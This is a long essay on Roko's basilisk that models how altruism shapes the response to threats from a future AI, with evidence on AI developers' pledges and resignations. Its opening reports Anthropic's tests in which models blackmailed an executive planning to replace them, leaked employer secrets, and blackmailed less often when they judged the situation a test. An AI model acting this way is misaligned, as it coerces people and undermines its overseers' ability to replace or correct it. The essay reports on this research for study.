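An AI that is running now and can send email doesn't need any of this. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 leading language models as an email assistant called Alex at an invented company. In the main blackmail test, the model had instructions to serve American interests. It could learn from the company's emails that an executive named Kyle was about to replace it with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair.

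Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80, and GPT-4o in 15. Llama 4 Maverick never did, though a small addition to its instructions raised its rate to 12%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed him.

The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail looked like the model's only way to protect its goals. Kyle's colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and the model couldn't reach anyone who could overrule him. Anthropic also acknowledged that putting the affair and the replacement so close together may have prompted the models to use both. At the time, the company knew of no such case in real use.

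It is hard to tell whether the models took the story to be real. In another 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it stated the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated it was in a test. This suggests that artificial tests could understate the problem, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

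The model's goal mattered a lot. In a related experiment, Claude Opus 4 could leak its employer's secrets to a rival company that shared the model's goals. It did so in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests, 18% when it was collective welfare, and 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. An AI that adds up lives is probably closest to the collective welfare case, so good intentions may reduce this kind of behavior without ruling it out.

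Later models did much better on these tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so a model acting on its own relied on what it had learned from other text, probably including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Training a model on thousands of examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations only lowered its average rate of misbehavior from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with far less training text.

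However, a good test score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios like the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. They warned that training on the test itself can hide a problem without solving it.

The blackmail rates also count only threats, not how often a model would have exposed Kyle if he had refused. Researchers could measure this by having him refuse in a few hundred runs. If an AI in Priya's laboratory threatened to punish her unless she gave up her weekends, she could ask a colleague to run the same model in the same situation and see what it did to people who refused. If it usually punished them, the threat would be credible, and she would have to decide whether to refuse.

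## What altruism changes

Suppose the threat is credible and Priya has to decide whether to refuse. Unlike the mayor, she cares about other people, and this complicates her decision in three ways. She values what the AI wants from her. The AI might threaten people she cares about instead of her. And she may be glad if the AI frightens her colleagues into working harder, even if she would rather not be threatened herself.

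### When the target wants what the threatener wants

Roko's numbers are too lopsided to help much here. If giving up a year of weekends really saved 6,250 lives, Priya would do it unprompted even if she cared very little about strangers. A year of weekends is 104 days, or about 1/280 of an eighty-year life, so she would only need to value a stranger's life at 1/1,750,000 of her own. Developers who take weekends off must either doubt that their work makes so much difference or care about strangers in a way that isn't proportional to the number of lives.

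A smaller example with invented numbers is easier to work with. Let B be the benefit Priya expects her extra work to bring other people, after allowing for her doubts, and let c be what she gives up to do the work. Her altruism weight, a, is how much she values a unit of benefit to others compared with a unit of benefit to herself. L is the loss she expects from punishment if she doesn't do the work.

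If nobody threatens her, she works only if aB is at least c. Under the threat, working is worth aB − c and resting is worth −L, so she works if aB + L is at least c. The threat therefore changes what she does only if

aB < c ≤ aB + L.

Let B be 100, c be 30, a be 0.2 and L be 25. Priya then values the benefits of the extra work at 20 but loses 30 by doing it, so without a threat she rests. Under the threat, she loses 25 if she rests and only 10 overall if she works, so she works. But she would rather be someone the AI never threatens, because complying is worth −10 to her and resting without a threat is worth 0. She should therefore precommit to refusing if she can and if this would stop the AI from threatening her.

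This conclusion doesn't depend on the numbers. A threat can change Priya's behavior only if she would otherwise have rested, and she would have rested only if that was better by her own values, which already include her concern for other people. So giving in to a threat is always worse for her than never having faced it. She therefore has a reason to refuse even though she wants the AI's plan to succeed, which answers the simplest worry about altruists. If she wanted it enough (a weight of 0.3 or more), she would already be working and the AI wouldn't need to threaten her.

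Altruism reduces what she gains by refusing. The last column of the table shows how reliable a refusal policy must be when L is 25.

| Altruism weight | Value of complying | Smallest L that makes her work | Refusing pays if refusers' risk of punishment is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 30 | She refuses even if punishment is certain |
| 0.1 | −20 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.2 | −10 | 10 | 40% |
| 0.25 | −5 | 5 | 20% |
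| 0.3 | 0 | None needed | She works anyway |

The AI might punish Priya even though she is known to refuse, because it has made a counter-commitment, has misjudged her or applies one rule to everyone. If it does so with probability r, she loses 25r on average by refusing and 10 by complying, so refusing is better only if r is below 0.4. In general, r must be below (c − aB)/L, which falls as she becomes more altruistic.

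Developers who care more about others are easier to threaten and have less reason to hold out. A completely selfish developer would rather suffer a punishment of 25 than give up weekends worth 30, so this threat works only on people who care at least a little about others. But a calculating AI would prefer a milder penalty, which makes refusing less risky. If L is only just above 10, Priya loses barely more by refusing than by complying, even if punishment is certain.

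Pride could make up for some of this. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* recommends giving agents both pride and a concern for others, but against Roko's AI these two traits work in opposite directions. To refuse a threat of 25, Priya would need to hate giving in by more than 15 units if her altruism weight were 0.2, and by more than 20 if it were 0.25. She would also have to hate working out of fear without hating the work itself.

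### Altruists as targets and as punishers

The economists Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, criticized the view that altruism makes families work better. They argued that it often makes people exploitable, which can leave everyone in the family worse off, including the exploiters. One reason they give is that an altruist may do something undesirable to discourage later exploitation. For example, a father who knows he would pay off any debt his son ran up might spend his savings on a boat so that his son can't count on the money.

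Priya could make the same kind of mistake. If she left AI research, no future AI would have much reason to threaten her. But if her ordinary weekday work is worth 500 to other people, giving it up is a loss of 100 by her own values, and it saves her from a loss of only 10. She would lose less by promising never to work on weekends, but that could still do harm. In an emergency, a weekend's work might be worth 200 to others, and she would then want to do it, since 0.2 × 200 − 30 = 10. Refusing only the extra work she would do out of fear harms other people least, though it is hard to check.

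Altruism is a weakness in a threatener too. Bernheim and Stark also pointed out that altruists have difficulty enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals. A benevolent AI would have this difficulty with everyone it threatened. Suppose it counts everyone equally, and a share p of the developers who would otherwise have rested comply with its threat. Each developer who complies brings others 100 and loses 30, which the AI counts as a gain of 70. Each one who refuses suffers a punishment of 25. On average the threat is worth

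70p − 25(1 − p) = 95p − 25

per developer, which is positive only if p is above 25/95, or about 26%. This is much more than the two developers in 1,000 who were enough when each gave the AI an extra hour. The difference arises because the benefit of the work was then hundreds of times larger than the harm of the punishment, and here it is only a few times larger. Even so, the AI's concern for its victims gives them limited protection, since the threat can be worthwhile when almost three quarters of them refuse.

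Povey (2012), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, analyzed how altruism affects punishment in a long series of moves, where players can punish one another for harmful behavior. He identified three effects:

1. Altruists are less tempted to harm others, so they need less deterring. In Priya's case, this is the gap between c and aB, which shrinks as she cares more.
2. Altruists are less willing to inflict punishment. This applies to the AI.
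3. Some punishments hurt altruists less. If the proceeds of a fine go to other people, an altruist gets some satisfaction from the money she loses.

In Povey's model, the second and third effects can outweigh the first. People who are almost perfectly altruistic may fail to cooperate where more selfish people would, because they are still sometimes tempted and their punishments no longer deter anyone. Reluctance to punish should be an even bigger obstacle for Roko's AI, which punishes people only after they have finished helping, while Povey's players can still influence one another's later moves.

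But fines would suit a benevolent AI well. Suppose it took 25 from every developer who had rested and gave it to people who would benefit just as much. An AI that counts everyone equally would lose nothing by this, so the 26% threshold disappears and the threat is worthwhile if even one developer gives in. Priya would lose 25 and value the benefit to others at 5, a net loss of 20, which is still enough to make her work. The most plausible punishment from a benevolent AI is therefore something like a tax, perhaps one that leaves her with a slightly smaller share of a very rich world. It is also much harder to argue that no benevolent AI would impose one. The AI's kindness would no longer be a reason against punishing her, but that still doesn't give it a reason to punish her once it exists.

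The AI might not need to punish anyone if developers expected it to be generous. According to the rotten kid theorem in economics, an altruist gets the outcome she wants only if selfish people act before she does. A selfish child will help to make the family richer if he knows that his mother will share out the total afterwards. In the Samaritan's dilemma, by contrast, the altruist has to act first, because people take less care of themselves if they can count on a rescuer.

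*Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2002) works out when each result holds. Acting first works for the altruist if, at the margin, a selfish person's action affects only his own payoff. Acting last works if the selfish person can't manipulate the price of his payoff, which is roughly how much the altruist must give up to make him better off. Roko's AI has to act last. If it would later make up for everyone's past sacrifices, even a selfish developer could give up her weekends without losing anything overall. But lost weekends are harder to make up for than lost money, and an AI that only added up benefits might have no reason to favor the people who had worked for it.

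### Welcoming the threat as a spur

As long as Priya acts on her own values, giving in can't be better for her than facing no threat, but people often don't act on their values. Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) discusses people who want to stop themselves from doing what they know they will later want to do. For example, a traveler who knows the late movie will tempt him asks for a hotel room without a television. Schelling observed that such people behave as if two selves took turns being in command, each trying to control what the other will do.

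Suppose that when Priya thinks carefully about her life on Friday evening, she gives other people's benefit a weight of 0.4, but on Saturday morning she acts on a weight of 0.2 and stays in bed. By her considered values, the extra work is worth 0.4 × 100 − 30, or +10, so she regrets every weekend she takes off. A threat that gets her out of bed is worth 10 to her, while a successful refusal policy is worth 0. On Friday she might therefore welcome the threat, and she would not want to precommit against it. Schelling repeats a story in which the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács told a visitor that he had managed to write so many books because of house arrest.

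Unlike a private resolution, a threat also involves another party who wants the person to follow through. Courts enforce promises to other people but not promises to oneself. Schelling pointed out that if he vowed to do twenty push-ups before breakfast, nobody else would have any interest in making him do them. An AI that wants to be built sooner does have an interest in Priya working weekends, although it loses that interest once it exists.

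She would need to be fairly sure that the threat would work. If there is a probability s that she stays in bed anyway and suffers the punishment, the threat is worth

10(1 − s) − 25s = 10 − 35s

by her considered values. This is positive only if s is below 2/7, or about 29%. Someone who often fails to do what she thinks she should, even when the consequences are serious, would be better off without the threat.

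Priya could also get herself to work by gentler means than the AI's threat. *Commitment Devices* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a commitment device as an arrangement that a person enters into to make it easier to fulfill her own plans. Priya never entered into the AI's threat, and she can't choose its terms. But she could agree with a friend to forfeit slightly more than 10 whenever she skips a weekend. This would be enough to make her work, and worthwhile as long as she kept to the plan a little more than half the time. If the forfeit went to a charity, it would have to be slightly above 12.5, because on Saturday she would still value the donation at a fifth of its amount.

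Priya can also cancel an agreement with a friend. Schelling worried about people who bind themselves too well, such as a man who arranges a heavy penalty for smoking and then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. Priya might become ill, have a child or come to believe that the project is dangerous. Her friend would probably release her from the agreement, but an AI that had committed itself to a simple rule might not.

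It isn't obvious that Priya's values on Friday evening are the ones that should count. Schelling began his lectures with a film of *Moby Dick*, in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns his wound closed. Ahab begs them to stop, but afterwards he doesn't seem to resent them. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors later. Then he began to doubt that his thanks would prove anything, and he noticed that it was easy to be brave about a hot iron he didn't have to face.

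*The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (Schelling, 1980) describes a milder case from Schelling's childhood. After seeing a film about an Antarctic explorer who had toughened himself against the cold as a boy, he decided to sleep with one blanket too few. He was warm when he made this decision each evening, but he woke up cold in the night and cursed himself for it. Similarly, Priya may settle on her weight of 0.4 when she is comfortable and somewhat pleased with herself, but she does the extra work when she is tired.

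Schelling reports the philosopher Jon Elster's proposal that usually only one of the two selves plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, and that this is a reason to treat the planner as the authentic one. This favors Friday's Priya. But planners can misjudge how hard their plans will be to carry out. If the burden of working when she is tired is 45, not 30, the work is worth −5 even with a weight of 0.4, and she would be right to stay in bed.

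One way to find out is to offer her the agreement with the friend. If she turns it down on a Friday evening, the weight of 0.4 probably reflects how she would like to see herself rather than what she values. But she might turn it down for another reason, such as not trusting the friend to be discreet.

Her word alone would be weaker evidence, because other people may pressure her to say that she welcomes the threat. Schelling's most persuasive objection to binding vows, in his own view, was that people might be coerced into making them "voluntarily". A Los Angeles judge had offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to be sterilized. Much milder coercion would be enough for a laboratory. If it hired only applicants who said they welcomed pressure to work harder, most applicants would say so.

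### Threats against people the target cares about

So far, the AI has threatened only Priya herself. It could instead threaten to harm other people, including people who don't exist yet. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* raised the possibility that an AI might create simulated people and mistreat them to blackmail somebody outside. Bostrom calls such mistreatment mindcrime. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines mindcrime as the mistreatment of a computational process that has moral value, and points out that an AI could commit it without affecting anything outside its box. In Armstrong's story about Dave, the AI tried to make him wonder whether he was one of the simulated people. A threat to harm simulated hostages can work even if Dave is certain he isn't one of them, as long as he cares about them.

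If the AI threatens others with a harm of H, Priya counts this as a loss of aH. The threat makes her do the extra work if a(B + H) is at least c. With the same numbers as before and a weight of 0.2, H has to be at least 50. For a developer with a weight of 0.1, H has to be at least 200, and for one with a weight of 0.25, only 20. A completely selfish developer has a weight of 0, so no threat against others would work.

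A benevolent AI would rather threaten Priya directly than threaten hostages, because it counts harm to the hostages in full while Priya counts only a fifth of it. Threatening hostages with 50 units of harm is worthwhile for the AI only if more than 42% of developers comply. Threatening each developer with 10 units gives them the same incentive and is worthwhile if more than 12.5% comply. An AI that doesn't care about simulated people would rather threaten hostages, because creating and harming them takes only computing power and it can increase H almost without limit. Priya should therefore expect hostage threats mainly from AIs that are indifferent to people, or from AIs whose designers forgot to make them care about simulated people.

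An AI like that is also likely to demand something harmful. In Armstrong's story, the AI wanted Dave to let it out. Extreme altruism protects people against Roko's AI, because they already do everything it could demand. It doesn't protect them against this kind of threat, because the more they care about others, the more ways there are to threaten them. For example, a perfectly altruistic guard, with a weight of 1, would do something that hurt others by 100 if he believed that refusing would hurt the hostages by 1,000.

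A benevolent AI might be easier to extort than one that only wants paperclips, because it cares what happens to simulated people. A hostage taker with a large computer can create as many of these victims as it likes. Threatening to torture them wouldn't move the paperclip AI, and anyone who wanted to threaten its paperclips would first have to get hold of some.

A refusal policy also has to work almost every time when the threat is very large. Suppose the AI threatens simulated people with a million units of harm unless Priya does the extra work. With a weight of 0.2, she counts this as a loss of 200,000, compared with a loss of only 10 if she complies. Refusing is better only if the AI would carry out such a threat with fewer than one in 20,000 known refusers. When the threat was against Priya herself, she could tolerate a 40% risk that the AI would carry it out.

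On the other hand, people who care about hostages also have stronger reasons to refuse. Unlike ordinary hostages, simulated ones may exist only because the hostage taker created them to make the threat. If a policy of refusing deters the hostage taker, it never creates them and nobody suffers. If people are known to give in, it has a reason to create more. Altruists care about these later victims, whom a selfish target could ignore.

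The LessWrong wiki uses the term "utility function inverter" for an agent that pressures others by threatening to bring about whatever they least want. Yudkowsky thinks sane agents should strongly oppose such tactics because they don't want to live in a world where negotiators commonly use them. He imagined a society that teaches its children to destroy all utility function inverters, but never to use the same tactic against them. He was writing about commitment races, not Roko's AI, but his point applies to any threat against hostages.

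How much an altruist should worry about encouraging later threateners depends on what they would demand. If they would all ask for harmful things, encouraging them would be a serious problem. If they would only ask other developers to do more useful work, an altruist might not mind so much.

### Wanting other people to feel the pressure

Priya may dislike the threat against herself and still approve of the same threat against her colleagues. If a colleague does the extra work, other people gain 100 and the colleague loses 30. Priya gives all of their welfare a weight of 0.2, so the net gain of 70 is worth 14 to her. Her own compliance is worth −10 to her. A threat that makes both her and one colleague do the work is therefore worth 4 to her, and one that makes her and nine colleagues do it is worth 116.

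Voters who support compulsory taxes often think this way. The economist James Meade wrote in 1973 that in an ideal society people would have split personalities, "acting selfishly in the market place and altruistically at the ballot box". Povey quotes this at the start of his thesis. Priya comes close to Meade's ideal if she rests on Saturdays but would vote for a rule making all developers work that day.

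Some of her colleagues might refuse and suffer the punishment, and Priya would count each punishment of 25 as a loss of 5. Leaving her own weekends aside, she would want the AI to threaten her colleagues if

14p − 5(1 − p) > 0,

where p is again the share who comply. This is true if p is above 5/19, or about 26%, which is also the AI's threshold. The two agree because Priya weighs all other people equally, just as the AI does, and only gives them less weight than she gives herself. Anyone who cares about others impartially, however little, will agree with a benevolent AI about when to threaten them.

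This makes refusal policies look less attractive when many people adopt them. The table shows how much Priya values each outcome if there are only two developers and nobody threatens either.

| | Her colleague works | Her colleague rests |
|---|---|---|
| Priya works | +4 | −10 |
| Priya rests | +14 | 0 |

If Priya's colleague has the same values, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and threatening each of them with a punishment of 25 solves it. If the colleague works, Priya now gets 4 by working and −11 by resting. If the colleague rests and is punished, she gets −15 by working and −30 by resting. So both work, neither is punished, and each is better off by 4 than if both had rested without the threat.

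If the AI leaves known refusers alone, Priya can do even better by precommitting to refuse, since she gets 14 if only her colleague has to work. But her colleague can precommit too, and if both do, they are back at 0. Each developer gains 10 by adopting a refusal policy, but when both adopt one, they bring back the dilemma that the threat had solved. The mayors didn't have this problem, because each mayor who refused made blackmail less profitable, which helped the others.

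Developers who follow a logical decision theory and know that they reason alike don't need the threat, because they both choose to work, as twins would. They can also refuse to respond to threats without losing anything, because they already do the work for other reasons. An imperfect connection between their decisions can be enough. If Priya has ten colleagues, working is the better choice for her when it goes with a rise of just over seven percentage points in each colleague's probability of working. The rise can't come only from a manager who inspired them all.

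Other developers could get the same result with an enforceable agreement, such as one in which they all promise to work a certain number of weekends and pay a fine for missing one. This would benefit them as much as the AI's threat, and they could choose the penalty, hear excuses and end the agreement if it went badly. Voters have similar powers over a tax. Nobody can vote on a threat from an AI that doesn't exist yet, and a developer who thinks the project is a mistake can't campaign against the threat. Priya's approval is a reason for her to accept such a threat, but not a good reason for her colleagues to do so.

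Her approval also depends on the extra work being useful, but frightened people may cut corners. Suppose there is a 7% chance that a frightened colleague's work does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100 units of good. The expected benefit falls to 93 − 70, or 23 units, which is less than the 30 units the colleague loses. Priya should then want the AI to leave her colleagues alone, and an AI that counted everyone equally would agree.

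If the work is useful, a general threat of 25 changes the behavior only of developers whose altruism weight is at least 0.05 and below 0.3. Those with lower weights would rather take the punishment, while those with higher weights would work without the threat. The AI needs more than 26% of the developers who would otherwise rest to be in this range, so its threat could fail because developers are too selfish or because they have learned to refuse.

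## How altruistic people are when the cost is their own

Whether a threat like this could work on real developers depends on how much they care about other people. In December 2010, a few months after Roko's post, LessWrong users were discussing his complaint that a senior member of the Singularity Institute had once criticized him for not being prepared, even in theory, to suffer torture for the cause. Carl Shulman, who worked with the Institute, phoned Roko and confirmed that he was the person Roko meant. The two had been roommates in Oxford and had often discussed thought experiments at home.

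Shulman said he had been arguing almost the reverse. In his account, Roko used to talk as if saving the world were his main motive, but Roko's answers to the thought experiments suggested that other motives easily outweighed it. Shulman told him to make more modest claims about his altruism rather than sacrifice more to live up to them. He wrote that almost nobody would accept serious and certain harm for a small chance of helping distant strangers, and he didn't make an exception for himself.

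He also thought that people who try to live as if they cared only about doing good usually become exhausted or disillusioned, and do less good than they would have in a more balanced life. If he is right, frightening developers into working every weekend could easily backfire, because those who burn out would stop working on weekdays too.

People are much more willing to accept a small risk of serious harm than a certainty of it. Shulman's example was a health worker who moves to a country where one aid worker in 10,000 suffers a violent attack. Many people would go, but they wouldn't accept a certain attack in return for doing 10,000 times as much good. Someone who multiplied harms and benefits by their probabilities would treat the two offers alike. Another user objected that only the risk beyond that of staying at home should count, but this doesn't affect the main point.

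The same habit of mind makes Roko's threat less frightening, because the punishment he describes is also a small risk of serious harm. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes a later comment in which he put the chance of coming to harm through these ideas at something like 1 in 500. For Priya, with fifty years left to live, a 1 in 500 chance of death means an expected loss of about 37 days, far less than the 104 days she would lose by giving up a year of weekends. She might reasonably keep her weekends and take the risk, unless she expected something much worse than death.

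### A parliament of motives

Shulman recommended that people treat their motives like parties in a parliament. He borrowed this model from Nick Bostrom, who had proposed it for people who aren't sure which moral theory is right. The more probable a theory seems, the more delegates it gets, and the delegates then bargain. Even a small group of delegates can get its way on the issues it considers most important by giving up its influence on others.

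In Shulman's example, someone gives a 10% probability to total utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much welfare as possible, and 90% to egoism, the view that they should look after themselves. They might donate part of their income to reducing existential risk and otherwise live completely selfishly. Shulman said he was happy to give his time to such work and pass up a better-paid career, but doubted these were big sacrifices, if they were sacrifices at all.

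If Priya's motives work like this, the egoists in her parliament normally outvote the utilitarians, so she rests on weekends. When she is threatened, the egoists would rather work than be punished. They then join the utilitarians in voting for work, which leaves no votes for rest.

The parties would disagree about a motion to precommit against threats. The egoists would support it if it spared Priya both the work and the punishment. The utilitarians would oppose it if the threat would have led her to do something useful. With nine of the ten seats, the egoists should win, unless the utilitarians care enough about this vote to offer something in return, such as accepting a smaller share of her income. So a developer with mixed motives would probably want a refusal policy, mostly for selfish reasons. This model is harder to calculate with than a single altruism weight because the result depends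 on how the parties bargain.

### Concern that stops growing

Shulman described his own wish to do good as bounded, meaning that no number of lives could make it grow beyond a certain point. This matters for Roko's argument because if Priya's concern for strangers grew in proportion to their number, she would need no threat when thousands of lives were at stake.

Suppose Priya would lose 30 units by giving up her weekends again. The table compares two versions of her who care almost equally about saving one stranger. The first values each life at 0.02 units, however many she saves. The second values saving n lives at 20n/(n + 1,000) units, which is about 0.02 for one life but always stays below 20.

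| Lives saved by her weekends | Value with proportional concern | Value with bounded concern | Smallest punishment that makes the second Priya work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 6,250 | 125 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 19.98 | 10.02 |

The first Priya works without a threat once 1,500 lives are at stake, but the second won't work without one, however many lives are at stake. Roko's threat therefore depends on people like the second Priya, whose concern for others levels off before it outweighs what she would give up to help.

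But refusing also troubles the second Priya less. The case against refusal policies for altruists was that 6,250 deaths are a terrible consequence of not giving in. She counts those deaths as a loss of 17.2, less than she loses by working. The argument works only if Priya cares very little about how many people are affected when she decides whether to help, but a lot when she decides whether to refuse.

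People can be this inconsistent. Priya may think about her weekends without picturing anybody dying, and do the arithmetic only when someone threatens her. But then she changes her mind mainly because of the arithmetic, and the punishment adds little, since a colleague could have shown her the same numbers without a threat.

A bound on altruism can also be fairly high. Shulman imagined a button that would condemn him to a week of torture. If he didn't press it, there was a 50% chance that the Earth would be destroyed, along with everyone he loved. He hoped he would press it if he had impossibly good evidence that the choice was real, which he never expected to have.

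Studies suggest that most people's concern levels off early as the number of victims grows. In the early 1990s the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked three groups how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people were willing to pay only about 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

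This was a hypothetical question, and each group saw only one of the numbers. People may have named a sum to express general support for birds, without thinking about how many there were. The psychologists Deborah Small and Paul Slovic and the economist George Loewenstein ran an experiment with real money. People who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a children's charity. They gave $2.38 on average after reading about Rokia, a hungry girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. When they read both, they gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have made Rokia's story less moving.

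These results fit the second Priya better than the first. They also suggest that citing "150,000 deaths a day" is a poor way to motivate anyone, including a developer who has known the figure for years.

### What people give

Economists often measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to pass to an anonymous partner. The partner can't respond, so a selfish dictator keeps everything. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred published experiments. About 64% of dictators gave something, and the average gift was about 28% of the money.

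This doesn't mean that the average person has an altruism weight of 0.28. If people only weighed a partner's dollar against their own, everyone with a weight below 1 would keep all the money. Dictators who share it must have some other reason, such as a sense of fairness or a wish not to look greedy. In 2014, Zhang and Ortmann reanalyzed Engel's data and confirmed most of his regression estimates of how different features of the experiments affect giving. Unlike Engel, they found that dictators are less generous if the rules also let them take money from their partner. Some of the giving in the ordinary game probably happens because giving is the only action the rules offer.

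The stakes in these games are also small. Outside the laboratory, Americans have given about 2% of their disposable income to charity for decades, much of it to churches and colleges they have some connection with. This is closer to Shulman's picture than the laboratory results are.

A few people do much more. Members of Giving What We Can promise to give at least 10% of their income, for the rest of their working lives, to the causes where they think it will do the most good. According to the Turkish newspaper article *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (Takvim, 2026), the organization began with 23 people in Oxford in 2009 and now has about 12,000 members in 120 countries. One of its founders, the philosopher Toby Ord, promised to give away everything he earned above £20,000 a year, which he expected to total about £1 million over his career. Even if only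 a billion people could afford the pledge, about one in 80,000 of them has taken it.

Giving a kidney to a stranger is a harder test, because money can't easily replace what the donor loses. The operation kills at most about 3 donors in 10,000, which for someone with forty years left is equivalent to losing about four days of life. Recovery takes perhaps six weeks. Even if the recipient gains only five years and the donor counts the whole recovery as lost time, donating is worthwhile by her own values if she cares about a stranger roughly one fortieth as much as herself.

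Only a few hundred people in the United States do this each year, out of about 260 million adults. Most of the others have probably never considered it, and many would be refused on medical grounds or are afraid of surgery, so their altruism weights aren't necessarily all below one fortieth. But many people who say they care about strangers would rather not think about this trade. It is also better than the trade Shulman had in mind, since the donor takes a small risk for a large and fairly certain benefit to the recipient.

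Altruists who would give a kidney or half their income are so rare that someone threatening people in general could ignore them. They may be more common among the people Roko had in mind, who had chosen to work on reducing existential risk or to fund that work.

### What AI developers promise, sign and give up

Direct evidence about AI developers' motives is scarce, so it helps to look at what they do when doing good requires personal sacrifice. Some have made large promises. Takvim reports that at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have taken the 10% pledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the 43rd person to take it, in 2010, when he was a student. Taking the pledge is some evidence of altruism, but it doesn't guarantee good conduct. Sam Bankman-Fried also took it, and he went to prison after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed.

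Anthropic's seven co-founders have gone further and say they will give away 80% of their shares in the company. Those shares were worth $112 billion at the initial offering price when Anthropic went public in late 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Roko wrote in 2010 that he knew of nobody who had given away 99.5% of their income. The founders would keep $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each, so they would give up very little that they would notice, even though 80% sounds close to Roko's figure. The student who gives a tenth of a small salary may be making a larger sacrifice.

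They also haven't given the money yet. As Takvim points out, the company tells investors in its documents that the promises aren't legally binding. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the following spring, so the delay isn't evidence of bad faith. The historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away, although he expects AI's new donors to feel more urgency.

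Earlier promises give some reason for doubt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the Giving Pledge in 2024, promising to give away at least half his wealth (Pollard, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pledges to donate most of his wealth*). Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites an Institute for Policy Studies report that the pledge's original American members have become 283% richer over 15 years. They may still keep their word, but so far many have earned money faster than they have given it away, as Shulman would have expected.

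Signing a letter is a smaller sacrifice than any of this. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

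It is hard to see what most of the letter's signers risked. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter didn't ask anyone to stop working, and Fortune (2026) describes it as a request for tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admired how carefully the drafters had worded it so that many people would sign. The letter called for groundwork, not an immediate slowdown, and didn't spell out the full danger.

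Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Some of them presumably thought signing publicly might harm them. Anonymous signers get no praise, so they may be the most clearly sincere. But they also gave up nothing by signing, and neither kind of signature can show how much a person would sacrifice.

Jacob Coxon's name is on the same list. Six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Other researchers had resigned over safety before him, but after years of work, so their shares had presumably vested.

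This is much better evidence of altruism than a signature. Coxon said the money had barely affected his decision, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). But he still has shares in OpenAI, so he didn't leave himself poor, and the resignation made him famous. He also described a persistent feeling of impending doom, which a person might give up a lot of money to escape. And he is only one person, who became well known partly because what he did was unusual.

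Coxon's colleagues aren't necessarily selfish for staying. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly said Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10% unless governments regulate it more strictly or the companies slow down together. He stayed at Anthropic, and he has taken the 10% pledge. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but keep building systems they fear because they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the risks. His posts are translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, from the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

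An outsider can't easily tell this reasoning from an excuse. Someone who believes her work protects the world and also earns a fortune from it doesn't have to find out which of the two keeps her there. Shulman's thought experiments were supposed to separate these motives, but they relied on honest answers. Coxon's colleagues could learn a little more about their own motives by asking whether they would do the same job for an ordinary salary.

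The developers who signed or resigned worry that AI is arriving too fast, whereas Roko's AI would demand work that makes it arrive sooner. Suppose Priya agrees with them and thinks that her extra weekends of work would harm other people by 100 units. If she gives others a weight of 0.2, a punishment has to be worth at least 50 units to make her work, compared with 30 if she cared only about herself, so here her altruism makes her harder to threaten. The AI could instead demand safety research, but it would then be threatening people like Coxon, who had moved from training models to safety work a week before he left.

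### Who worried about Roko's threat, and who acted on it

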